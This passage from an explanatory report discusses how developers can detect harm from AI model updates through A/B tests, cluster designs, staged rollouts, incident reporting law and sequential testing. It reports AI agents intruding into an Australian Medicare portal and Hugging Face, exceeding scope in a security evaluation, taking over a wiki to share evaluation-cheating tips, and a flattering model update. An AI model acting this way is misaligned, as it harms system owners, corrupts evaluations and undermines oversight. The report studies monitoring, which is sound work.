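where *Z* is 1 for a user on the new version and 0 for a user on the old one, and *p* is the share of all users who have the new version. The rate before the update is *a*. A user's own switch to the new version adds *b*, and everyone else's switch adds *g*. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, use the same model for sellers in an online marketplace, with *p* as the share of a seller's competitors who are affected by a change.

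During an A/B test, the rate is *a* + *b* + *gp* with the new version and *a* + *gp* with the old one. The difference is *b*, because both groups are equally exposed to the effects of other people's versions. At full release, *Z* and *p* are both 1, so the rate rises from *a* before the update to *a* + *b* + *g*. The test therefore measures only *b*/(*b* + *g*) of the full increase.

The table uses *a* = 5, *b* = 1 and *g* = 4 per 100,000 users a week.

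| Share on the new version | Rate with the old version | Rate with the new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | | |
| 1% | 5.04 | 6.04 | 1 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1 |
| 50% | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 99%, with a 1% holdout | 8.96 | 9.96 | 1 |
| Everyone | | 10 | |

The test shows a fifth of the update's harm at every stage. For a service with ten million users, the team would expect the update to harm 100 more people a week, but it would harm 500 more. A larger test would make the team more confident in its estimate without correcting it. A long holdout wouldn't help either, because the harm rate in the holdout group would also have risen, from 5 to nearly 9.

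The rise in the old version's rate is the only visible sign of a problem, but detecting it requires an unreliable comparison with past rates. When 1% of users have the new version, the rise is only 0.04 per 100,000, which is far too small to detect.

Interference can also oppose the direct effect. Suppose the new version makes slightly more harmful mistakes but needs much less computing power, so fewer requests from either group go to the weaker backup model. With *b* = 1 and *g* = −3, the A/B test would show a rise of 1 per 100,000, but full release would lower the rate by 2 per 100,000. A developer who trusted the test would reject an update that makes the service safer. With *b* = −1 and *g* = 4, the test would show a fall of 1 per 100,000, but full release would raise the rate by 3 per 100,000.

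The linear model is a simplification, because some effects appear only once *p* passes a threshold. For example, a jailbreak might work only on the new version, and each person who gets it working might show it to four others. If 10% of users have the new version, an average of 0.4 of those four can use it, so the jailbreak reaches an average of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, people before it dies out. Above 25%, each person passes it to more than one other who can use it, on average, so it can keep spreading. At full release, the number of new people using it quadruples with each round of sharing, at least until most interested people have seen it.

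Computing capacity has a similar threshold. If the servers can handle 20% more work than the old version needs, and the new version needs 50% more, the service runs short only when the new version's share passes 40%. A rollout that goes from 10% to half of all users would cross both thresholds in one step, and the test at 10% would have shown no sign of either.

### Assigning whole groups to one version

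To measure *g*, a developer has to compare people surrounded by the new version with people surrounded by the old one. The developer can give the same version to everyone in a cluster, such as an organisation, a region or a set of people who communicate often, or switch the whole service between versions over time. Each design can capture only some kinds of interference.

| Kind of interference | Organisations | Regions | Social clusters | Alternating over time |
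|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output passed to others | Among colleagues | Within the region | Among friends | Only if harm follows quickly |
| Shared documents and group chats | Most work documents | Most | Group chats | Poorly, because old text remains |
| Misuse techniques | Rarely | If they spread in a local language | Among friends | No, because people remember them |
| Competition | Only among colleagues | Local jobs and customers | Rarely | Only if the outcome is quick |
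| Computing capacity | Only with separate servers | If the region has its own servers | Only with separate servers | Yes |
| Pooled feedback | Only with separate training | Only with separate training | Only with separate training | No |

If all interference stayed inside clusters, people in new-version clusters would experience *p* = 1 and the others *p* = 0, and the difference between them would be the full *b* + *g*. In practice, some influence crosses cluster boundaries. If a share *s* of the influence on each user comes from inside the cluster and the rest from users in general, half of whom have the new version, the difference is *b* + *sg*. With *s* = 0.75 and the values in the earlier example, a cluster test would show an increase of 4 per 100,000 instead of the true 5, which is still much more accurate than 1.

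Holtz and colleagues tested this approach on Airbnb. They grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search session, because those listings probably compete for the same bookings, and capped each cluster at 1,000 listings. From 16 to 21 March 2019, Airbnb raised guest fees on some listings and lowered them on others, in an experiment covering 2,602,782 listings. The researchers assigned fee changes to individual listings in a random quarter of the clusters and to whole clusters in the rest.

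The higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing when listings were assigned separately, and by 0.277 when whole clusters were assigned together. The researchers conclude that at least 19.76% of the first estimate, plus or minus about nine percentage points, came from interference. Guests who saw both kinds of listing could switch to the cheaper ones, which made the fee appear to reduce bookings more than it would if every listing charged it. The 19.76% is a minimum because guests could still compare listings in different clusters.

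The direct effect and the interference had opposite signs here, as expected when people compete. The researchers doubt that hosts were copying each other, since only 21.3% had looked at another host's listing in their area in the previous month. Interference seemed to account for more of the estimate where guests were scarce (about 29%) than where rooms were scarce (about 12%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

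Another Airbnb experiment resembles a model update more closely, because it changed an algorithm that advises people. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020) tested an update to the software that suggests prices to hosts. When they assigned listings individually, the update appeared to reduce bookings by 0.106 per listing. They estimated that interference accounted for 54.16% of this reduction, but the estimate was not statistically significant. Hosts could ignore the suggestions, which diluted the update's effect, so the experiment could detect only very severe interference. Chatbot users can ignore advice too, and the harms in question are far rarer than bookings.

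### What clusters cost

Assigning whole clusters increases the design effect, so a cluster test needs more users. With 10,000 users per cluster and a correlation of only 0.001 between users in the same cluster, the design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.001, or about 11. If each user counts once, detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per 100,000 takes about 5.2 million users (517 clusters) per group instead of 470,000. A service with ten million users would have only 1,000 clusters, so it would fall slightly short even if it put half of its users on the new version.

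The correlation may also be higher than 0.001 when interference is strong. If a jailbreak spreads among colleagues, misuse will be concentrated in a few organisations. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the design effect to about 101.

But a cluster test can still need fewer users than a user-level test if it measures a much larger effect. In the example with *b* = 1 and *g* = 4, a user-level test has to detect *b* alone. Even if the comparison rate stayed at 5 per 100,000, detecting a rise to 6 would take about 8.6 million users per group. With perfectly separate clusters, the test would have to detect a rise from 5 to 10, which takes 5.2 million. Clustering is at the greatest disadvantage when there is little interference.

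Microsoft has faced this trade-off because business customers usually want all their staff to have the same features. In a chat tool, for example, it would be confusing if only some colleagues could start a conversation. Microsoft's *Why Tenant-Randomized A/B Test is Challenging and Tenant-Pairing May Not Work* reports that the smallest detectable effect was at least ten times as large when tests assigned whole organisations instead of individual users. Because the required sample grows with the square of the precision, closing that gap would take roughly 100 times as many customers. Organisations also vary greatly in size, and one huge customer can distort the results for its whole test group.

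Microsoft recovered some of the lost precision by adjusting for past behaviour and excluding values above the 99th percentile. Excluding those values may be sensible when counting how often people open an app, but if a harm affects only 5 users in 100,000, all of them are above the 99th percentile and every case would be removed. Even with these methods, Microsoft advises teams to assign whole organisations only when they have to.

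### Varying the share within clusters

A cluster test gives *b* + *g* as a single number, so a developer can't tell from it how much of the harm comes from other people's versions. In 2008, Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed a design that separates the two. It suits vaccine trials, where an unvaccinated person is safer if most of their neighbours are vaccinated.

In this two-stage design, the developer first randomly assigns each cluster a share, such as 20% or 80%, and then gives the new version to that share of its users, chosen at random. If interference stays within clusters and the earlier values hold, the harm rates per 100,000 users are as follows.

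| Share of the cluster on the new version | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 8.2 | 9.2 |

Within a cluster, the rates for the two versions differ by 1, so *b* is 1. Users of the old version have a rate 2.4 higher in the 80% clusters than in the 20% clusters. Because *p* is 0.6 higher in the 80% clusters, *g* is 2.4/0.6, or 4. The developer can then forecast that full release will add *b* + *g*, or 5 per 100,000, even though no cluster has moved entirely to the new version.

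The forecast relies on two assumptions. The first, which *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls partial interference, is that people affect others in their own cluster but nobody outside it. The second, which *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) describes as widely used, is that only the share of people with the new version matters, not who they are. This second assumption can easily fail for a chatbot. A jailbreak will spread much further if the person who finds it runs a popular forum than if they have no audience.

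This design can capture only interference within its clusters, so assigning different shares to organisations will reveal little about interference through public forums or shared servers. With only two shares, it can't distinguish an effect that rises steadily with the share from one that jumps at a threshold. A developer could look for a threshold by using shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, but each share would have fewer clusters, making the estimates less precise.

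### Alternating versions over time

In a switchback experiment, the developer gives everyone the old version for some hours and the new version for others, in random order. In each period *p* is either 0 or 1, so the developer can get *b* + *g* by comparing periods, without knowing who influences whom.

Switchbacks work best for computing capacity. A queue of requests can build up and clear within an hour, and a switchback would reveal a shortage that an ordinary A/B test hides because both groups slow down equally. Switchbacks work badly for effects that outlast the period. A document with an invented clause is still there after the developer switches back, and people who learned a jailbreak under the update will try it again under the old version. Such carry-over makes the old version's periods look worse and the update look safer. Holtz and colleagues thought the design unsuitable for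 Airbnb because guests often return over days or weeks before they book.

Users would also find it strange if the model's personality changed several times a day. More seriously, switching the whole service exposes everyone to an update the developer has not finished testing. Running the experiment in only one region with its own servers would reduce that risk and still show whether the new version overloads the servers.

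### Using the stages of a rollout

A staged rollout already varies *p*, so its data may contain signs of interference. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a LinkedIn test in which the difference between the groups shrank as more users got the change. The users were competing in a marketplace, so the change probably became less of an advantage as more competitors got it. When users encourage each other, such as when they comment more because their friends do, the difference usually grows.

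Checking whether the difference changes is easy, but it would fail in the example above, where the difference stays at 1 throughout. Han and colleagues also offer a more general test, which checks whether users who kept the same version across two stages had larger changes in outcomes if more of their contacts received the new version. To find out how strong a pattern chance alone would produce, they shuffle the other users' assignments many times and recalculate.

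The test doesn't require an accurate map of who influences whom. An inaccurate map makes the test more likely to miss interference but doesn't cause extra false alarms. LinkedIn uses these methods to screen all its marketplace experiments. A chatbot developer could do the same by grouping people who share documents or a company account, and reserve the more demanding cluster tests for updates that fail the screen. But the test can show only that interference exists, and it might well miss interference when the harm is as rare as 5 per 100,000.

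### Models that learn from both groups

Jeunen argues that interference is common even when users never interact, because competing models often learn from the same pool of data. He demonstrates this with a simulation of five methods for choosing which of 11 items to recommend. Some methods always choose the item that looks best so far, while others try less promising items to learn more about them.

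When all the methods in the simulation learned from pooled data, two that rarely experimented did very well because they learned from the others' experiments. When each method learned only from its own data, Thompson sampling, which experiments a lot, went from one of the weakest to the best, and another method that experiments rose from last to second. An A/B test with pooled data would therefore have picked a method that performs worse on its own. The simulation is far simpler than any real service, as Jeunen says, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

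Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found signs of the same problem in a large commercial recommender. The company had promoted recently published content in a quarter of countries. Consumption of recent content also rose in the other countries, especially those whose tastes overlapped with the test countries'. This is only a correlation, but one would expect it if the algorithm learned from the test countries which new items were good and then recommended them to everyone.

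One remedy is to train each version only on its own group's data, but this gives each version less to learn from, and in a 1% test the new version would have almost nothing. Brennan and colleagues note that a developer can at least make the comparison fair by using two groups of equal size and leaving all other users out of the analysis. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes keeping the pooled data but weighting each item based on how likely it was to come from one group or the other. This worked better than the alternatives in simulations.

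A language model's weights usually stay fixed during an A/B test, so the same bias is more likely to enter through parts of the service that change faster. For example, the new version might be vulnerable to an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak, and the developer might retrain its misuse filter on flagged conversations from both groups. The retrained filter would then protect users of the old version from an attack they might otherwise have faced later, so the old version would look safer than if it had been deployed alone.

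Training on pooled user feedback can do more damage after the test than during it. If users of a flattering version like the April 2025 GPT-4o update give 1% of the ratings that a developer uses to train its next model, those ratings may have little influence, but after full release nearly all the ratings would come from users of that version. To measure the effect, the developer would have to train two successors, one on ratings from users of the flattering version and one on ratings from users of the old version, and compare how often they flatter people.

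## Harms that comparing users cannot show

Many serious harms leave no record that a developer can link to one version of the model, so even a test with millions of users and no interference would miss them.

Suppose a criminal uses the new version to write to a thousand pensioners, and its more natural prose persuades twice as many of them to send money. The victims have no account with the developer, so they are in neither test group. The criminal has an account but looks like a satisfied customer. A grader may miss the fraud, because a polite letter about an overdue invoice reads the same whether or not the invoice exists. Cluster tests can measure spillovers between users, but they miss this harm unless someone traces the letters back to the account that produced them.

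Even when the victim is a user, the harm may happen where the developer cannot see it. Someone might stop taking a medicine after talking to a chatbot and be in hospital a month later. The hospital doesn't know about the chatbot, so the developer doesn't hear about the admission. Suppose 5 in every 100,000 users are harmed this way, and the developer learns of one case in 200, whichever version the person used. The comparison between versions is still fair, but the recorded rate is only 1 in 4 million users. Detecting a doubling of the harm would take about 94 million users per group instead of 470,000.

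### Attackers and business customers

A developer can assign accounts to versions at random, but an attacker with many accounts can choose which one to use. If 1% of accounts have the new version, an attacker who opens 300 accounts has a 95% chance of getting the new version on at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The attacker can then try a forbidden request on both versions and carry out the attack on the one with weaker safeguards.

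Attackers with accounts on both versions can choose the one that is easier to misuse, which can make a modest improvement seem to eliminate misuse. Suppose attackers get 1,000 harmful replies a day from the old version, and would get 700 if they could use only the new one. While only 1% of accounts have the update, attackers keep using their accounts on the old version, and the test shows almost no misuse of the new one. At full release, misuse falls by only 30%. If the new version is easier to misuse, attackers switch to their accounts that have it, and the test exaggerates the danger. A holdout group, which stays on the old version after the release, also keeps that version's known jailbreaks available to anyone who opens enough accounts. Giving the same version to all accounts that share a device or payment card would help, but only against attackers who reuse them.

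A developer may not know who its business customers' users are. A company that runs a tutoring app might send every request under one API key, whether it has one pupil or 50,000. Customers also often decide when to change models, so the developer can't assume that those on the new version resemble those on the old. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2024 finding that developers do not know how people use their models unless the businesses in between monitor that use and report it to them. Privacy commitments may prevent those businesses from doing so.

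### One catastrophic event

A catastrophe may happen only once, and one event gives almost no information about a rate. When one event is observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.025 to 5.6, a range of more than 200-fold.

Knowing which version was involved in a catastrophe may not help much. Suppose the new version is ten times as dangerous per user, but only 1% of users have it. The first catastrophe would still have about a 91% chance of occurring on the old version, because 99 times as many people use it. Comparing the versions would require waiting for more catastrophes, which the test was supposed to prevent. Engineers can learn more from how a single event happened, which they can investigate by trying to reproduce it on both versions in a closed environment.

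### The agent in the Australian portal

Agents make these problems more pressing because they act directly on other people's systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given it the harmless task of researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and expected it to use published figures. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed anyone's medical records.

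The agent was not in public use. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) reports that the incident happened during internal training and evaluation. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes the statement, the model was experimental, internal-only and never intended for release, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

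So no A/B test or staged rollout could have caught it. An agent with an internet connection can harm strangers during training, and monitoring that starts at release would miss those harms. A developer can treat the stages before release as safe when the model only writes text that no outsider receives. The case is weak evidence of how often released agents do such things, because they have safeguards that this one lacked.

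OpenAI discovered the intrusion only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on official correspondence, the intrusion happened on 19 June and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency running the portal uses for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

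The agency hadn't noticed either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for improper use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case.

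### Working from individual cases

When comparing users can't reveal a harm, a developer has to start from individual cases. User complaints are the easiest to collect, but they come only from people who notice the harm and know whom to tell. For example, a fraud victim seldom knows that a model wrote the letter that deceived them, let alone which model.

Outsiders have found several of the recent agent incidents. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI had established that its own models were responsible, according to a company statement quoted by Common Dreams. On 3 August, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the permitted scope during a cybersecurity evaluation. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and used it to share tips for cheating on evaluation tasks, according to Fortune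 (2026). OpenAI discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

A threat investigation starts with one such case and searches for others like it, including cases that nobody reported. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data, and that it had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

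Public incident databases, by contrast, depend on what other people disclose. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, a similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects its cases automatically from the news. Such a monitor could not have listed the Medicare intrusion until the prime minister revealed it in late September. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues also complained about depending on news coverage.

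Comparing companies using these collections can mislead. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have published more about its agents' misbehavior.

### Proportional reporting ratios

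Drug regulators also have to look for harm in voluntary reports, often without knowing how many people took each drug. One of their methods is to check whether a suspected side effect makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. If *a* reports about the drug mention the side effect and *b* do not, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for the comparison drugs, the proportional reporting ratio is

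[*a*/(*a* + *b*)]/[*c*/(*c* + *d*)].

Suppose 12 of the 400 complaints a chatbot developer receives about the new version involve self-harm, compared with 30 of the 3,000 about the old version. The shares are 3% and 1%, so the ratio is 3. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1.5 to 5.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common screening rule in drug safety requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from equal shares) of at least 4. Here the statistic is about 10, so the result passes.

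A regulator would treat that result as a reason to read the reports, because the ratio can reach 3 even if the model has not become more harmful. The last two rows of the table show what the developer might have received in other circumstances.

| Version | Self-harm complaints | Other complaints | Self-harm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 30 | 2,970 | 1% |
| New version, as observed | 12 | 388 | 3% |
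| New version, if there had been no news story | 4 | 388 | 1% |
| New version, if the update had not fixed a fault | 12 | 1,188 | 1% |

In the third row, self-harm complaints about the new version would have made up their usual share of all complaints, but a news story prompted eight more people to complain. In the fourth, the update fixed a fault that would have caused 800 complaints about something else, such as lost files, so the 12 self-harm complaints made up a larger share of a smaller total.

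Unlike most drug regulators, a developer usually knows how much people have used each version. Suppose the new version has handled 10 million turns and the old one 25 million. Both then have 1.2 self-harm complaints per million turns, while complaints of all kinds have fallen from 120 to 40 per million. That would suggest that the fixed fault is the explanation.

The developer can't rule out publicity by counting complaints per turn, because a news story raises that rate too. But it can check whether the complaints arrived after the story and when the events they describe took place. Complaints from an A/B test are easier to interpret if users don't know which version they have, since publicity should then affect both groups about equally.

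The ratio can also miss a real problem. If an update triples self-harm complaints and every other kind of complaint, the ratio stays at 1. Because most people who are harmed never complain, no version of this calculation measures how common the harm is.

### Legal duties after release

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet this duty. The code is voluntary, and developers may show that they comply in another way. But the Act's rules are binding, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information or recalling models, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

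*California SB 53* (2025), a state law in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In NIST's report, which imposes no duties, Rao and colleagues draw on three workshops and 87 papers to describe the problems of monitoring AI systems after release. They found no settled standards for this monitoring.

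| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developers monitor the model after release, for example through user feedback and anonymous reporting channels | Developers publish their own procedures for finding incidents |
| Incidents covered | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Mainly catastrophic harm, and death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control |
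| Deadline | From 2 days for infrastructure and 5 for cybersecurity breaches to 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The EU deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analyses AI policy, points out that a signatory must report an infrastructure disruption even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. A developer therefore can't wait for a comparison to settle whether its model was the cause. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also maintains that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That position should make companies less reluctant to report early.

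Both sets of rules concern individual incidents, so a developer could follow them without measuring how often a harm occurs. An update that doubled the share of users who depend on a chatbot might not produce any reportable cases. California's threshold is especially high because its definition of a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

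The Australian intrusion would probably have fallen outside both California's and the EU's reporting rules. It injured nobody, so most of California's definition of a reportable incident would not cover it. The EU code's five-day reporting deadline can apply to cyberattacks by a model, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to notify Australia after documenting the intrusion. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so even an intrusion into a European portal might not have triggered the deadline. California goes further in one respect, requiring large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

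It may also be unclear where to send a report. One of NIST's workshop participants didn't know whether to report a model's behaviour through the same channels as ordinary security flaws. OpenAI treated the Medicare intrusion as an ordinary flaw, and its email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it.

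### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the safety frameworks that California requires and compare them with what a company did after a known incident. They can also replay public conversations through a released model to look for large changes in its replies. But they can't search the logs of agents in training, and they have little access to official incident reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Under the EU code, developers send reports to regulators but don't have to publish them.

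Much of what the public knows about the Australian case comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released after a senator asked for them. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its public statement at the end of the month, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from the portal. OpenAI may have learned more in between, and Kwon told the inquiry that it is better to notify people early, even with partial information. But if the email had stayed private, outsiders could not have known that the company's account had changed.

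## Deciding when to widen, halt or reverse a rollout

Giving an update to more users produces evidence about it faster, but also exposes more people to any harm it causes. The expected number of extra harmful replies before the team detects a problem is the rise in the harm rate multiplied by the number of turns the new version has handled by then. If an update adds 5 harmful replies per 100,000 turns and handles 10 million turns a day, it causes 500 extra harmful replies a day.

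Most of the damage from a wide stage happens between detecting a rise in harmful replies and restoring the old version. Suppose a test needs 400,000 turns from the new version to detect the rise. Those turns contain 20 extra harmful replies on average, whether they take ten hours to collect or twelve minutes, so the size of the stage would hardly matter if the team could act immediately. The table uses the imagined service with 100 million turns a day and assumes that the team needs one more day to confirm the alarm and restore the old version.

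| Share on the new version | Time to collect 400,000 turns | Extra harmful replies by then | Extra harmful replies during the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 hours | 20 | 50 |
| 10% | 58 minutes | 20 | 500 |
| 50% | 12 minutes | 20 | 2,500 |

A developer needs small stages if its graders are slow or it cannot quickly return to the old version. It also needs them if it is worried about a harm that takes weeks to develop, because adding users does not make such a harm appear sooner.

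### Setting the pace from a risk budget

Many companies choose the stages by habit. According to *SQR*, LinkedIn's staff used more than 300 different sequences of percentages in 2015, and a typical experiment went through four steps of about six days each. LinkedIn replaced this with a formula. The risk of giving an update to a share *q* of users is

|*δ*| × *r* × *q*,

where *δ* is the relative change in some metric and *r* is the share of traffic that the update affects. LinkedIn sets a floor under *r* and *q*, so that a terrible update still counts as risky when it reaches very few people. The owner of each metric decides how much risk is tolerable in a day. If an update doubles a harm across all traffic, *δ* and *r* are both 1, and an owner who will accept a 5% rise in the service's daily total can allow a stage of at most 5%.

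Each day, LinkedIn's software estimates the risk and recommends the largest of five stages (1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%) at which that risk is tolerable. When the company replayed 484 past experiments, the software took 71% of them to the 50% stage, in about half the time they had actually taken, and stopped the rest. It would have widened 58% after one day of data at 5%, and a full week of data never changed that recommendation. However, the replay could not show whether the early recommendations were right.

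Two of LinkedIn's settings would be dangerous for rare harms. Because the company has other systems for catching bad experiments quickly, it accepts up to a 20% chance of widening an update that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of wrongly holding one back. If the data are inconclusive after seven days, the software recommends widening. For a harm that occurs once in 10 million turns, a week at 1% of the imagined service would contain fewer than one case on average, so the data would nearly always be inconclusive and the update would go to more people by default. A developer could keep the formula but hold the update when the data are inconclusive.

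*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes a way to limit harm across a whole release. The release team sets the total harm it will accept and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, then divides that chance among the stages. If ten stages share a 5% chance equally, each gets 0.51%, because 0.9949¹⁰ is about 0.95. Before each stage, an algorithm uses the results so far to find the largest group that can receive the update within the limit.

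Suppose the budget is 100 extra harmful replies, and early results put the rise at 1 per 100,000 turns with a standard error of 2. To keep the risk at 0.51%, the team has to allow for a rise of about 6.1 per 100,000, so the next stage can handle about 1.6 million turns. If more data shrink the standard error to 0.5, the next stage can handle about 4.4 million. (This simplified version ignores the harm already done and chance variation within the next stage.)

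In simulations with a 5% limit, the releases exceeded their budgets only about 1.2% of the time. But the method failed when the update became more harmful from one stage to the next, because it relies on the future resembling the past. It also assumes that one user's exposure to the update doesn't affect other users. Growing dependence on a chatbot would break the first assumption, and a jailbreak that spreads between users would break both. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on staged releases mostly concerns software judged by engagement or system metrics, and that there has been little formal study of how well it applies to models whose inputs keep changing.

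### Why daily checks cause false alarms

An ordinary significance test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team checks the results once, at a time chosen in advance. A team watching a rollout would rather check every day and stop at the first bad result, but each check gives an update with no effect another chance to produce a significant result by luck. With ten equally spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) report in *Always Valid Inference* that constant checking can more than double the false-alarm rate within 10,000 observations. If the test has no limit on its length, a false alarm is certain.

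*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that engineers at Netflix often repeated tests designed to be run only once, because they wanted to catch faults early. The resulting false alarms can send developers looking for faults that do not exist and make them trust the tests less.

### Testing after every reply

A sequential test keeps the false-alarm rate under control however often the team looks. Suppose a developer knows that a harm normally occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns and wants to detect a doubling. At some point in the rollout, the normal rate would have produced *μ* cases, and the team has observed *k*. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, gives the probability of *k* cases under each rate. Dividing the probability under the doubled rate by the probability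 under the normal one gives

[(2*μ*)<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−2*μ*</sup>]/[*μ*<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−*μ*</sup>] = 2<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−*μ*</sup>.

The team's running score is the logarithm of this likelihood ratio, *k* ln 2 − *μ*. Each harmful reply adds 0.69 to the score, and every 20,000 turns subtract 1.

At the normal rate, 400,000 turns would produce 20 cases. If the team has observed 36, the score is 36 ln 2 − 20 = 4.95, which is above a stopping line of ln 16 = 2.77, so the rollout stops. With 30 cases, the score is 0.79 and the rollout continues. It would take 33 cases to stop it.

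The line comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who divided the desired power by the acceptable false-alarm rate (0.8/0.05 = 16). He paired it with a lower line, here ln(0.2/0.95) or −1.56, at which the team concludes that the harm has not doubled and ends the test. The 5% false-alarm rate is approximate and depends on the team ending the test when it reaches either line.

A team that wants to keep monitoring whatever the score can use Ville's inequality, which *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies to spotting AI agents that are about to fail a task. If the update has no effect, the likelihood ratio averages 1 at every look, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. A line at ln 16 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 6.25%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires a line at ln 20, or 3.00, which takes 34 cases to reach instead of 33.

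Sequential tests also stop sooner when the harm is worse. On average, the score reaches 3.00 after roughly 160,000 turns if the harm has doubled, and after about 10,000 if it has increased tenfold.

### Comparing two live groups

The Poisson test relies on an accurate baseline. Suppose the harm rate rises from 5 to 8 per 100,000 for reasons unrelated to the update, such as a frightening news story. The score then drifts upwards and crosses ln 16 after about 510,000 turns. This is a serious weakness because rates vary from week to week.

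The team can avoid it by comparing the new version with the old one over the same period. If both handle the same amount of traffic and the update has no effect, each new case is equally likely to come from either. If the update has doubled the rate of harm, the chance that a case comes from the new version is 2/3. Each case under the new version therefore adds ln(4/3), or 0.288, to the score, and each case under the old version subtracts 0.405. Lindon and colleagues suggest comparing shares of events in this way when events arrive slowly, because the method remains valid if usage changes during the test.

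With 36 cases under the new version and 20 under the old, the score is only 2.25, which is too low to stop the rollout. The counts match the earlier example, but the 20 is now an observed count that also varies by chance. If the old version handles 99% of traffic and produces 1,980 cases, the same calculation gives a score of 4.89. Comparing a 1% stage with everyone else is therefore almost as informative as comparing it with a known baseline.

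Johari and colleagues also describe always-valid confidence intervals, which contain the true difference throughout the test with, say, 95% probability. The team can halt the rollout when the whole interval is above zero and widen it when the interval's upper end falls below the tolerable margin. But these intervals are wider than ordinary ones, typically by half or more. If the old version produces 50 cases in a million turns and the new version produces 55, the ordinary interval for the difference runs from about −15 to 25 per million, while the narrowest always-valid interval runs from about −26 to 36.

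Companies already use such methods routinely. Adobe offers always-valid intervals in its testing service (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023, *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*). At Netflix, a sequential test took about 65 seconds to detect slower video starts and 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped videos from playing. The company's older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. The sequential test was this fast because Netflix users start videos constantly. A chatbot harm that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 turns provides far less data, and someone has to grade the replies before the harms can be counted.

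### What vaccine monitoring learned

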